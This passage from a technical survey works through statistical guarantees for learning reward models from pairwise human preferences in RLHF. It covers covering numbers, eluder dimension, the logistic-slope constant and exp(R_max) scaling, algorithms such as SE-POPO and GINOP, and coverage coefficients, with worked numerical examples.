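A reward class with continuous weights has infinitely many members, but many of them are nearly identical. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions needed so that, for every member of the class, one of them gives reward differences within ε of that member's on every pair. Changing each reward difference by at most ε changes the log-likelihood of each choice by at most ε, and the total over n choices by at most nε. With ε = 1/n, replacing the MLE with the nearest of these functions therefore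 changes the total log-likelihood by at most 1. The finite-class proof then works with log N(1/n) in place of log|R| and a slightly larger constant.

For a linear reward with d weights, covering the space of weights is like laying a grid over a d-dimensional ball. If the weights have length at most B and the feature differences have length at most F, about (3BF/ε)^d functions suffice, and the logarithm of that number is d log(3BF/ε). With 4,096 features, BF = 5 and ε = 1/33,000 for 33,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 13d. Covering is more general than the linear argument, but where both apply, its bound is looser by a logarithmic factor.

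Zhan and colleagues use bracketing numbers instead. A bracket is a pair of functions that bound the predicted probabilities of both outcomes from below and above on every pair, with a total gap of at most ε. The bracketing number is how many brackets it takes to enclose every member of the class. Brackets suit likelihood arguments because the upper function limits how well any member inside can fit the data. The upper function's two values can sum to slightly more than 1, but with ε = 1/n the excess multiplies the average likelihood ratio by at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e. With only two outcomes, covering and bracketing numbers are of the same order, because brackets can be built by adding and subtracting ε/4 around each function in a cover with accuracy ε/4 in probability.

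Their theorem covers every reward function whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum, not only the MLE. In both the finite-class and linear proofs, if a reward function's total log-likelihood is ζ below that of r*, the limit on Σᵢ hᵢ rises by ζ. So these bounds apply to a trained network, regardless of the training method, if it fits the data about as well as the true reward does. Nobody can check this condition directly, because the true reward is unknown.

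### The eluder dimension

An online learner needs a second measure of the class. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how long a sequence of inputs can go on surprising a learner that remembers all the earlier ones. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses a version for comparisons. The uncertainty of the pair in round t is

Uₜ² = max over r, r′ in R of (Δₜ − Δ′ₜ)² / ( λ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₜ₎ (Δᵢ − Δ′ᵢ)² ),

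where Δ and Δ′ are the reward differences under r and r′, and λ is a positive constant. It is large if two functions can agree on all the earlier pairs and still disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum of min(1, Uₜ²) over any sequence of T pairs.

Suppose one prompt has a baseline response and 1,000 alternatives. One candidate reward function gives every response reward 0. Each of the other 1,000 candidates gives reward 1 to a different alternative and 0 to everything else. The class has 1,001 members, so log|R| is about 6.9. But a learner that has compared 999 alternatives with the baseline and found none with reward 1 still cannot rule out that the last one has it. With λ = 1, each first comparison of an alternative contributes 1 to the sum, so the eluder dimension is at least 1,000. For a linear reward with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d,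 up to a logarithm, because the rewards along d independent directions determine the rewards along all others.

Offline estimation does not need this measure, because it averages the error over the same kinds of pairs that produced the data. If each of the 1,000 pairs is equally likely, a function that misses the one good alternative has an average squared error of only 0.001. (It also leads to a poor policy, which offline theorems prevent by requiring coverage.) An online learner, by contrast, may choose the very pair on which its estimate is worst. By the definition of Uₜ, the squared error on the next pair is at most

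Uₜ² · (λ + total squared error on earlier pairs).

The likelihood argument bounds the bracketed term by a multiple of log(|R|T/δ), so summing over the rounds gives the eluder dimension times this logarithm. This product appears in the paper's online regret bound for the KL-penalized objective. The paper's offline theorem instead has log(|R|/δ) and a coverage coefficient.

A neural network class can have a small log covering number but a very large eluder dimension. A single ReLU neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b). With w = 2u for a unit vector u and b = −1, its output is 1 at x = u and 0 at any unit vector whose dot product with u is at most 1/2. In 24 dimensions, there is a known set of 196,560 unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are at most 1/2. Setting u to any one of them makes the output 1 at that vector and 0 at all the others, as in the example with 1,000 alternatives. The neuron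 has only 25 parameters, so the logarithm of its covering number is modest, yet its eluder dimension is at least 196,560. An online theorem that holds for "general function classes" may therefore give no useful bound for even a very small network.

### The best-fitting deep network

The bounds so far assume that the class contains the true reward. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption with smoothness. A prompt is a point in a d-dimensional cube, every prompt has the same finite set of possible responses, and the reward of each response is a smooth function of the prompt. The smoothness s is roughly the number of bounded derivatives this function has. With s = 1, for example, the difference in a response's reward between two prompts is at most proportional to the distance between them.

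The reward model is a fully connected ReLU network whose size depends on the number of comparisons, n. A larger network can approximate the true reward more closely but can also fit more noise. To balance these two errors, Luo and colleagues fix the width at a multiple of d^(⌊s⌋+1), where ⌊s⌋ is s rounded down, and let the depth grow almost as fast as √n when d is much larger than s. Because the constants are large, their formulas give about 43,000 layers of about 45,600 units each for s = 1, d = 10 and n = 16,384.

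They also assume that the comparisons connect all the responses on the menu, which is the graph condition Shah and colleagues used for ranking. Under these conditions, the squared error of the MLE reward, summed over responses and averaged over prompts, is of order n^(−s/(d+2s)), up to logarithmic factors. The bound also grows at least as fast as the number of responses to the power 1.5, so it can be useful for a menu of ten responses but not for one containing all possible paragraphs.

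A margin condition then links reward error to the quality of decisions. It limits the share of prompts on which the best response would beat some alternative with probability less than 1/2 + t. That share must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α between 0 and 1 measures how clear people's preferences are. At α = 1/2 the limit is proportional to t, so it is half as large for t = 0.05 as for t = 0.1. As α approaches 1, the limit shrinks toward zero, so very few prompts can have a winning probability close to 1/2.

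To use the condition, Luo and colleagues split the prompts at a reward gap η between the best response and the runner-up. Prompts with a smaller gap are rare, and they count the loss on each as at most η. On the others, choosing the wrong response requires a reward error larger than η, which happens on a share of prompts of at most about E²/η², where E² is the average squared reward error. The best choice of η gives a suboptimality of order (E²)^(1/(3−2α)), and inserting the rate for E² gives

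suboptimality of order n^( −s / ((d+2s)(3−2α)) ).

With d = 10, s = 2 and α = 1/2, the exponent is −1/14, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) times as many comparisons, whereas halving the linear bounds takes four times as many.

Part of this slowness comes from the proof. On a prompt with a clear winner, the loss from a wrong choice is at most the sum of the reward errors there, but Luo and colleagues use the largest possible loss instead. Using the actual errors improves the exponent from 1/(3−2α) to 1/(2−α), or from 1/3 to 1/2 with no margin condition (α = 0). Their rate for E² is also loose, because they bound the gap between training and expected likelihood uniformly over the class. For a class of fixed size, this gives an error of order 1/√n, while the square-root argument above gives 1/n. Classical regression on functions of this smoothness achieves n^(−2s/(d+2s)), an exponent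 twice theirs. If both improvements held together, halving the suboptimality in the example would take about 38 times as many comparisons. The dependence on d would remain because it comes from assuming only smoothness, and under that assumption no proof technique makes the rate useful with thousands of input dimensions.

This analysis assumes that training finds the network in the class with the highest likelihood, and Luo and colleagues leave optimization out of scope. In their simulations, they trained networks on 16,384 comparisons, with 10 input dimensions and two responses per prompt. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13, and repeated each configuration 50 times. As the networks grew, the suboptimality fell and then rose, with a broad range of sizes close to the best. This pattern agrees with the predicted trade-off, but the networks were thousands of times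 shallower than the theorem prescribes.

A second experiment replaced the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. The trained models made worse decisions, and their results varied more. This supports the advice to remove unclear labels but does not directly test the margin condition. The condition concerns how far apart the true rewards are, and the experiment changed only how well the labels reflected them.

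### Networks that stay close to their starting weights

Analyses based on the neural tangent kernel come closer to describing training. Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w, and w₀ its random starting weights. Near the start,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The right side is linear in w, and the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) serve as fixed features. In a sufficiently wide network, each weight has to move so little to fit the data that the approximation stays accurate throughout training. The tangent kernel is the dot product of the gradients at two inputs.

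There are as many of these features as weights, so d would be useless as a measure, and an effective dimension replaces it. Up to constants, the effective dimension is Σⱼ log(1 + mⱼ/λ), where the mⱼ are the eigenvalues of the summed outer products of the gradient differences, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from w₀. Suppose λ = 1, two eigenvalues are 100, and a million others are 0.0000001. Then the two large eigenvalues contribute 4.6 each and the million small ones contribute 0.1 in total, so the effective dimension is 9.3.

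Verma, Dai and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to online comparisons in *Neural Dueling Bandits*. Their learners estimate the reward with a neural network and select pairs by an upper confidence bound or by Thompson sampling, which acts on a random plausible reward function. For a fixed reward scale, the regret over T rounds grows as the effective dimension times √T, up to logarithmic factors. This avoids the very large eluder dimension of the full network class because the network is limited to functions that small changes to its starting weights can produce.

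In this regime the loss is nearly convex in the weights, so gradient descent can get close to the best fit. The guarantee therefore applies to trained networks, but the required width grows polynomially with the number of rounds, and the internal features hardly change from their random initial values. Reward models built from language models, however, have a fixed width and start from pretrained weights, and developers often train all the layers so that the features adapt.

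### A bound from the network's gradients

A covering number is hard to calculate for a real network, and the tangent-kernel approach restricts how far the weights can move. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid both problems by bounding the error in the weights directly. Zhu and colleagues had extended their linear lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but their bound contains a constant that does not shrink with more data. Under certain conditions, the new bound goes to zero as n grows.

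The analysis again uses a data covariance matrix, with gradients in place of features. Each comparison has a gradient of the reward difference with respect to all the weights, and the matrix is the average of the outer products of these gradients. If its smallest eigenvalue, μ, is positive, changing the weights in any direction changes some predicted comparison, and the data can determine all the weights. Chen and colleagues prove one version of the bound with gradients at the true weights and another with gradients at the learned weights, which a developer can calculate.

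The bound accounts for the complexity of the reward class without using a covering number. It depends on the number of weights, limits on the first three derivatives of the reward over the whole weight space, and the smallest slope of the logistic curve. For nonlinear rewards, the theorem also requires the permitted length of the weight vector to be small relative to these derivatives.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no guarantee when μ = 0. As with linear rewards, μ is always zero when there are more weights than comparisons. In many architectures, μ is zero for any amount of data. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving those going out leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero along that direction. Attention layers in language models have a similar redundancy because they multiply pairs of weight matrices. The theorem therefore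 provides no guarantee for a fully trained language-model reward model.

Even for small networks, a computable bound may be too large to use. With 84 weights, 150 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound on suboptimality exceeds 1,000 reward units whatever the data, because the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average eigenvalue. Reducing the bound to 1 unit would take at least 150 million comparisons.

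Those sizes match the paper's experiment, which used a simulated running robot and preferences generated from its built-in reward. A reward model with 84 weights, trained on 100 comparisons, correctly predicted 73% of 10,000 preferences. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, while adding 50 samples chosen to increase μ at the learned weights raised it to 96%. This is good evidence that gradients can help select informative comparisons for a small model, but the accuracy is far higher than the bound could have predicted.

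Unlike the analysis of Luo and colleagues, the version at the learned weights measures coverage for the network that training produced. Its proof still assumes that those weights fit the data at least as well as the true weights.

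## Reward scale and the flat ends of the logistic curve

Most of the error bounds so far contain the curvature constant κ, and the examples kept it small by keeping rewards within a few units of each other. When one response can be far better than another, κ is enormous. It comes from the slope of the logistic curve, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), whose reciprocal is

1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

κ is the value of this expression at the largest allowed reward difference, R_max. The same expression determines how hard it is to measure the gap between two responses. If the true gap is z and people compare the pair n times, the estimated gap has a standard error of about √((2 + e^z + e^(−z))/n).

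| True gap | Chance that the worse response wins | 1/σ′ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The last column grows so fast because, when the better response is almost certain to win, almost all the information is in the upsets, the rare comparisons that the worse response wins. The standard error is then about one divided by the square root of the number of upsets, so a standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 upsets. At a gap of 10, only one comparison in 22,000 is an upset. A set of 1,000 comparisons at that gap has a 96% chance of containing no upsets. If it contains none, a gap of 12 or 20 fits the data slightly better than the true gap, and the MLE is the largest gap that the reward class allows.

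When the reward gap between two responses is large, a single comparison almost always favors the better one, so choosing between them doesn't require knowing the size of the gap. The size matters when a learner has to infer something else from it, such as another reward difference. Suppose responses A, B and C to one prompt have rewards 10, 9 and 0. If people compare A with B directly, about 20 comparisons measure the difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. If they compare only A with C and B with C, the same precision takes about 240,000 comparisons in total, split equally between the two pairs, because A and B both win nearly every time against C.

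### How papers state the range

Papers put different quantities in the exponent. Zhu and colleagues assume that features have length at most L and weights have length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB, and two rewards can differ by up to 2LB. Their Lemma 3.1 nevertheless evaluates the formula at LB. Their theorem for rankings split into pairs uses 2LB, and their theorem for the full ranking likelihood replaces κ with e^(4LB). For LB = 5, the three values are about 150, 22,000 and 485 million. For pairs, 2LB is the safe choice, because LB is enough only if L limits the feature differences instead of the features.

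*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lets rewards range from −S to S, so its κ is about e^(2S). Other papers let rewards range from −R_max/2 to R_max/2, so their κ is about e^(R_max). These values agree because R_max is the largest difference between two rewards, which is 2S in the first paper.

An exponential in R_max can enter a guarantee for three reasons. The analysis may treat every comparison as if it had the smallest possible slope. The learner may have chosen pairs with nearly certain outcomes. Or the available comparisons may lack the information needed to learn the reward.

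### Slopes at the pairs people compared

Lemma 3.1 is loose even when every comparison has the worst slope. If all n comparisons have a gap of 10, the true standard error is √κ/√n, but the lemma's bound shrinks as κ/√n. With a single feature and C = 1, the bound falls to 0.1 only after 49 billion comparisons, while the standard error reaches 0.1 after 2.2 million. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) removes the extra factor of √κ by building the confidence set from likelihood ratios. This agrees with the finite-class argument of the previous section, where a careful last step left a single κ in the squared error.

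More is lost when the gaps vary, and the slope weights of Das and colleagues reduce this loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, trace the idea to work by Faury and colleagues in 2020 on logistic bandits. In that problem a learner picks one item at a time and sees a yes or a no, such as a click, with probability σ(θ·v) for an item with features v. Faury and colleagues gave each observation its own slope as a weight:

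H(θ) = λI + Σₛ σ′(θ·vₛ) vₛvₛᵀ.

An estimate of θ is enough to compute the weights. If the estimate of θ·v is within 1 of its true value, each weight is correct to within a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Earlier analyses gave a regret of order κ√T over T rounds. The weighted analysis gives order d√T + κd², so the term containing κ does not grow with T. In 2021 Abeille and colleagues sharpened the first term to d√(s·T), where s is the slope at the best item. Both results measure regret in the probability of a yes, so mistakes on the flat end of the curve are hard to detect but add little regret. In RLHF, regret is measured in reward, and a mistake that hardly changes a winning probability can still add a full unit of regret.

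Comparisons have a compensating advantage when the learner compares two nearly optimal responses, because their reward gap is near zero, where the slope is 1/4. In a logistic bandit, the best item may have a 99% chance of a yes, and a learner that keeps choosing it stays on the flat end of the curve. Weighting by slope does not by itself lead the learner to compare nearly optimal responses, and the regret bound of Das and colleagues still contains √κ. So does the bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, who keep the unweighted covariance because updating it takes less computation.

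### Measuring a large gap in small steps

Suppose a prompt has six responses with rewards 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. To estimate the gap between the best and worst, people can compare neighboring responses and add up the five estimated gaps. The variances also add up, so a total standard error of 0.1 allows each pair a variance of 0.01/5 = 0.002. At a gap of 2, the variance is about 9.5 divided by the number of comparisons, so each pair needs 9.5/0.002, or about 4,800 comparisons, and all five need about 24,000. Comparing the best and worst directly takes 2.2 million comparisons to reach the same standard error.

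With links of a fixed size, the total number of comparisons grows only with the square of the gap. A gap of 20 takes ten links and about 95,000 comparisons, while the direct method would take 49 billion. The best link size is about 2.4. Shorter links need fewer comparisons each, but the errors from the extra links outweigh that saving. Longer links reach the flat part of the curve.

Comparing only neighboring items along a line was one of the worst designs in the ranking results of Shah and colleagues. Those results assume a fixed range of scores, so comparing the two ends of the line is about as informative as comparing neighbors. When the range is wide, comparisons between distant items provide almost no information, and the line becomes a good design.

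The chain requires responses of intermediate quality. If a prompt has only a right answer and a wrong one, with a reward gap of 10, there is only one pair to compare, and the 2.2 million comparisons are still needed. A reward model that shares weights across prompts may be able to use comparisons from other prompts instead, provided that the features that separate the two answers differ by smaller amounts in those pairs.

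### SE-POPO and its rising comparison policy

A learner does not know in advance which responses form a good chain. Many online methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, every good response beats the reference response, as in the example of A, B and C above, and the labels can no longer be used to tell which good responses are better.

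*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO, an algorithm designed to avoid this scaling. SE-POPO runs in stages. In each stage, the current policy supplies one response and a fixed comparison policy supplies the other. The comparison policy is the reference policy in the first stage and the final policy of the previous stage after that.

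Within a stage, the learner fits its reward function to the choices by maximum likelihood, with a bonus for reward functions under which some policy would often beat the comparison policy. Other exploration methods give a bonus for high predicted reward. Because SE-POPO measures both its bonus and its errors in terms of winning probability, the analysis of a single stage never divides by a small slope of the logistic curve. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in winning probability is of order √(dT log(|R|/δ)), plus a KL-penalty term that is negligible for small β.

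The remaining step is to turn winning probabilities into rewards. Let y* be the best response, y the learner's and y′ the comparison policy's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

Without the condition, no such inequality holds. For example, if y*, y and y′ have rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the loss is 1, but the probabilities that y* and y beat y′ differ by only 0.00008.

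The stages make the condition true. While the comparison policy is far below the best response in reward, the best response would beat it almost every time. A policy that nearly matches this win rate must also beat the comparison policy almost every time, so its reward must be higher by more than 1. Each stage therefore raises the reward by at least 1 on most prompts. After about R_max stages, the comparison policy is within 1 of the best response on most prompts, and the inequality applies. The stages form a chain of policies like the chain of responses above, except that the learner produces each policy itself.

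The theorem gives a sample complexity of order d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ)/ε² for finding a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound with a factor of κ leads to a sample complexity with a factor of κ². At R_max = 10, κ² is 485 million and R_max⁷ is 10 million, and the polynomial remains smaller for any R_max above about 7. If the regret bound has √κ instead, the sample complexity has κ, and the polynomial is smaller only when R_max exceeds about 21. The result matters more for showing that exponential dependence on R_max can be avoided than for the size of its bound.

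Whether the bound is polynomial also depends on what d means. The main theorem assumes that winning probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. An appendix replaces d with a coefficient related to the eluder dimension. Under the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards, winning probabilities are not linear in the reward features, and this coefficient may grow with κ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a theorem by Bakhtiari and colleagues that the standard eluder dimension grows with κ for logistic models. The bound is clearly polynomial in the tabular case, where d counts the possible comparisons.

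Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training, with a reward model in place of human judges. They compared it with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, which has a reward-based one. On held-out prompts, the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge and corrects for length, the rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. These gains are small, and the researchers had tuned the strength of both bonuses on AlpacaEval. The simplified version also drew both responses from the current model, so the experiment did not test the staged comparison policy.

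A separate experiment tested the choice of pairs more directly by running iterative DPO in two ways, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of them from the initial policy. After three rounds, the two versions beat the initial model at similar rates, 91% and 89%, but their average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The published table lists these two rewards the other way round, but the paper's discussion and its main results, where the first version also scores −0.02, indicate that the entries are swapped.) When a policy already beats a weak model almost every time, a higher reward barely changes its win rate, so comparisons with that model's responses are of little use for telling good policies apart or for training them.

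### κ as a one-time cost

SE-POPO's theorem applies to the policy at the end of training. Two papers from September 2026 bound regret over the whole run for general reward classes, and in both bounds the term that grows with √T does not depend on κ.

GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, fits the MLE reward f̂ in each round and keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. It then compares the two responses that maximize

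f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′),

where ω(x, x′) is the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about the gap between x and x′. The first two terms favor good responses. The last favors informative pairs and is zero when the two responses are the same. The average regret of the two responses in a round is at most ω.

The proof uses a link between slope and regret. If the reward gap between the compared responses is large, at least one of them must be far from optimal. The slope at the compared pair therefore falls short of its maximum of 1/4 by at most half of that round's regret. This means the curve is flat only at comparisons with high regret, and a learner with low total regret cannot make many of those. The total regret R satisfies an inequality of the form R ≤ a + b√R, which implies R ≤ 2a + 2b². κ enters only through b, and b² grows only logarithmically with T.

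Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend the argument beyond linear rewards by defining a version of the eluder dimension that weights each disagreement by the slope of the logistic curve at the true reward gap. Disagreements on the flat ends of the curve, which are hard to detect from labels, therefore count for little. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order d, without a factor of κ.

The other algorithm, SI-CDB, allows a new prompt in every round, while GINOP works with a fixed menu. Zhang and colleagues choose the first response a to maximize the MLE reward r₁. They then choose the second response b, together with a plausible reward function r, to maximize

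r₁(b) + 2[ (r₁(a) − r₁(b)) − (r(a) − r(b)) ].

This again combines a high estimated reward with disagreement about the gap. With these coefficients, the combined regret of a and b is at most the error of r₁ on the gap between them plus twice the error of r on the same gap. When both errors are small, both responses are nearly optimal and the slope is close to 1/4. The proof separately bounds the number of other rounds. Zhang and colleagues stress that both responses must be good even if only the first one matters to the user, because an optimal first response next to a poor second one still produces an uninformative label.

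The table gives the regret for linear rewards, omitting constants and logarithms. B is half of R_max. For d = 10, the last two columns show how many rounds pass before the √T term exceeds the term with κ.

| Method | Regret | Rounds at R_max = 2 | Rounds at R_max = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier worst-slope methods | κd√T | never | never |
| GINOP | d√T + κd³ | 900,000 | 5 trillion |
| SI-CDB | d√(BT) + κ²d²B² | 800,000 | 3 × 10²¹ |

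GINOP's leading term matches a known lower bound of order d√T. Das and colleagues believed that a factor of √κ was unavoidable when performance is measured by reward. These results remove it for regret, but only over a very long run. The bound for GINOP becomes smaller than the earlier ones after about d⁴ rounds, or 10,000 in this example, but at large reward scales the "lower-order" term dominates for any realistic number of labels. Neither paper shows that this term has to be so large.

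Ben Yahmed and colleagues also ran simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, using linear, kernel and neural-network rewards. GINOP had lower regret than the earlier methods, except for one multi-phase kernel method that performed similarly. The theorem cannot explain this, because with d = 10 and 2,000 rounds the term κd³ exceeds the largest possible regret at any reward scale. A more likely explanation is that most earlier methods explore too much because they build κ into their exploration bonus. Zhang and colleagues outline an approximate implementation but report no experiments. Both algorithms search over all plausible reward functions in every round, which nobody knows how to do exactly for a large network.

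SI-CDB builds on the localized eluder dimension of Bakhtiari and colleagues. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that the original proof has a gap because it requires the estimate to be accurate for every possible option but counts only the rounds in which the estimate was inaccurate for the option played. This objection does not appear to affect SI-CDB's theorem, because its regret argument requires accuracy only on the compared pair, which the labels control.

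### When offline data make the exponential real

Xie and colleagues, who developed XPO, conjectured in 2024 that online learners might be unable to avoid the exponential. The results above count against this, because an online learner can choose pairs with small gaps. An offline learner must use the pairs in its dataset, and offline bounds often contain an exponential too, such as the factor e^(2R_max) in the bound for χPO, a corrected form of DPO. Whether this factor is intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model depends on the data.

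In the example with A, B and C, suppose a dataset compares A with C 1,000 times and B with C 1,000 times, but never A with B. Either A has reward 10 and B has 9, or the reverse. In both cases there is an 84% chance that C never wins. When that happens, the dataset is the same in both cases, so any learner has to guess which of A and B is better. Averaged over the two cases, it picks the worse one at least 42% of the time. Reducing this error rate to 5% takes at least 13,600 comparisons of each kind, and that number grows by a factor of e with every unit added to the rewards of A and B.

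No algorithm can remove the exponential factor for such data. Yet the data are excellent by the usual measure. A and B each appear in half of the comparisons, and the coverage factor in Zhu and colleagues' policy bound is only about 1.4 if the features of C serve as the reference vector. A guarantee that describes the data only by this kind of coverage must therefore contain an exponential factor. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for offline learning has no such factor, so when they call their method optimal up to a constant, that constant includes κ.

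The exponential disappears if comparisons with small gaps are enough to connect the responses that matter. The slope-weighted covariance makes this precise:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(Δ*ᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where Δ*ᵢ is the true reward gap in comparison i and uᵢ is the feature difference. In large samples, the standard error of an estimated reward difference a·θ is about √(aᵀH⁻¹a/n). Suppose a fraction p of the comparisons have gaps of at most 2, and these alone cover the direction a well. Each of them has a slope of at least 1/9.5, so the variance is at most 9.5/p times what those comparisons would give if every slope were 1. This holds for any R_max, because the comparisons with larger gaps can only add information.

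Drawing both responses independently from the same policy often achieves this. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B with probability 1% each and C otherwise. Only one pair in 5,000 compares A with B, but those pairs alone are enough to estimate the difference in reward between A and B to a standard error of 0.5 after about 100,000 comparisons in total. Using only the pairs that include C would take about 6 million. The number of comparisons needed when using the direct pairs depends on how rarely the policy produces good responses, not on how bad C is.

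InstructGPT's data look favorable in this respect because the typical reward gap of about 1.6 is far from the flat ends of the curve. By contrast, if a dataset always paired a strong model's response with a weak model's, its labels would be nearly unanimous and easy to predict, but they would give little information about which of the strong model's responses is best.

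## Coverage: which comparisons the data must contain

The earlier sections bounded the average error on compared pairs. A coverage coefficient converts that average into an error for a particular policy. Papers define this coefficient in several ways, which differ mainly in how far they let the reward model generalize from one response to another.

### Density ratios

Suppose both responses in every comparison are independent draws from π_ref, and let E be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reward difference in such a pair. If the reward class is unrestricted, the relevant quantity is how much more often a policy π gives its responses than π_ref does:

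C^π = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

This average density ratio is 1 when the two policies agree. Statisticians call C^π − 1 the χ² divergence.

To see how it enters a bound, take the reward model's error on each response and subtract the average error on that prompt under π_ref. The subtraction changes no comparison and no choice of policy. What remains has mean zero under π_ref, and its mean square is E²/2. By an inequality that *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses for the same purpose, the square of its mean under π is at most (C^π − 1) · E²/2. Therefore

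error in J(π) − J(π_ref) ≤ E · √( (C^π − 1)/2 ).

Now suppose π_ref gives the best response with probability 0.01 and π always gives it. Then C^π = 1/0.01 = 100, and the bound is 7.0 times E. In the earlier example with a million candidate reward functions and 10,000 comparisons, E was at most 0.30, so the bound is 2.1. A bound of 2.1 is useless when rewards differ by at most 1, and lowering it to 0.1 would take 4.3 million comparisons. The factor of 7.0 is exact if the reward model errs only on the best response, so a better proof could not remove it for an unrestricted class.

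The KL divergence of the same policy is only log 100, about 4.6. The table adds two policies that give one rare response 1% of the time and the other responses in their usual proportions. The table also lists the worst-case density ratio, the largest value of π/π_ref, which many theorems use in place of the average.

| Policy | Average ratio C^π | Worst-case ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
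| Always gives a response of reference probability 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Gives a response of reference probability 0.0001 1% of the time | 2.0 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Gives a response of reference probability 10⁻¹⁰ 1% of the time | 1 million | 100 million | 0.17 |

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so C^π is always at least e^KL and can be far larger. A KL penalty can therefore keep a policy's KL divergence from π_ref small while its coverage coefficient is very large. The last row overstates the danger, though, because if reward errors are bounded, the error on a response that the policy gives 1% of the time can shift the policy's expected reward by at most 1% of that bound.

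### Coverage through the reward class

Density ratios ignore generalization. A response that π_ref never produces has an infinite ratio, even if its features are an ordinary mixture of features that people have compared many times. The coverage factor in the policy bound of Zhu and colleagues accounts for this. For a linear reward it is

‖ Σ_D^(−1/2) ( E[φ(x, π(x))] − v ) ‖,

the distance from the policy's average features to a reference vector v, with directions that the comparisons cover poorly counting for more.

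If each response has its own weight and v is the average feature vector under π_ref, the square of this coefficient is exactly (C^π − 1)/2, or 49.5 in the example with probability 0.01. Suppose instead that a single feature determines the reward. The best response has the value 1.5, and the remaining responses are split evenly between the values 0 and 1. The squared coefficient is then 1.9, so the same accuracy takes about 1/26 as many comparisons. Having only one weight to estimate reduces the number further.

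Zhan and colleagues extend the idea to any reward class. For a target policy π and a baseline distribution μ_ref, their coefficient is the largest value, over all reward functions r in the class, of

E[ Δ* − Δ_r ] / √( E_data[ (Δ* − Δ_r)² ] ),

or zero if that is negative. Here Δ* and Δ_r are reward differences under the true reward and under r. The numerator compares a response from π with one from the baseline, and the denominator is the root-mean-square error of r on the kinds of pairs that people compared. The coefficient is large if some reward function in the class fits the data well and yet badly undervalues the target policy. Overvaluing it does no harm here, because a pessimistic learner misses a good policy only by undervaluing it.

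When the baseline has the same distribution as the second response in each compared pair, this coefficient is at most the square root of the worst-case density ratio. In the example with probability 0.01, this bound is 10, and the coefficient is 7.0 for the class of all functions. For linear rewards, the coefficient never exceeds the feature-based one computed with the same pairs and baseline. When the baseline is the target policy, the coefficient is zero, because comparing a policy with itself requires no data.

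### Why preferences need a reference vector

Theorems for numeric rewards usually set v = 0. Zhu and colleagues show why this fails for preferences, using two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) or its negative, so the data covariance has a 1 for the second feature and 0 everywhere else, and the weight of the first feature can't be learned from any number of comparisons.

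With v = 0 and a small constant λ added to the diagonal, the coefficient for the first response is

√( 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ) ).

The coefficient is about 100 at λ = 0.0001 and grows without limit as λ shrinks. Yet the unknown weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cannot affect which response is better. Setting v = (1, 0) removes it. The difference is then (0, 1), and the coefficient is at most 1.

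Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v. Zhan and colleagues use a baseline distribution for the same purpose with general rewards.

### One good policy or every policy

Let Ĵ be the value of a policy under the learned reward, and let π̂ be the policy that maximizes it. Measuring J and Ĵ relative to the same baseline,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ],

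because Ĵ(π*) is at most Ĵ(π̂). The first bracket is small if the data cover π*. The second concerns π̂, which depends on the random labels and could turn out to be any policy in the class.

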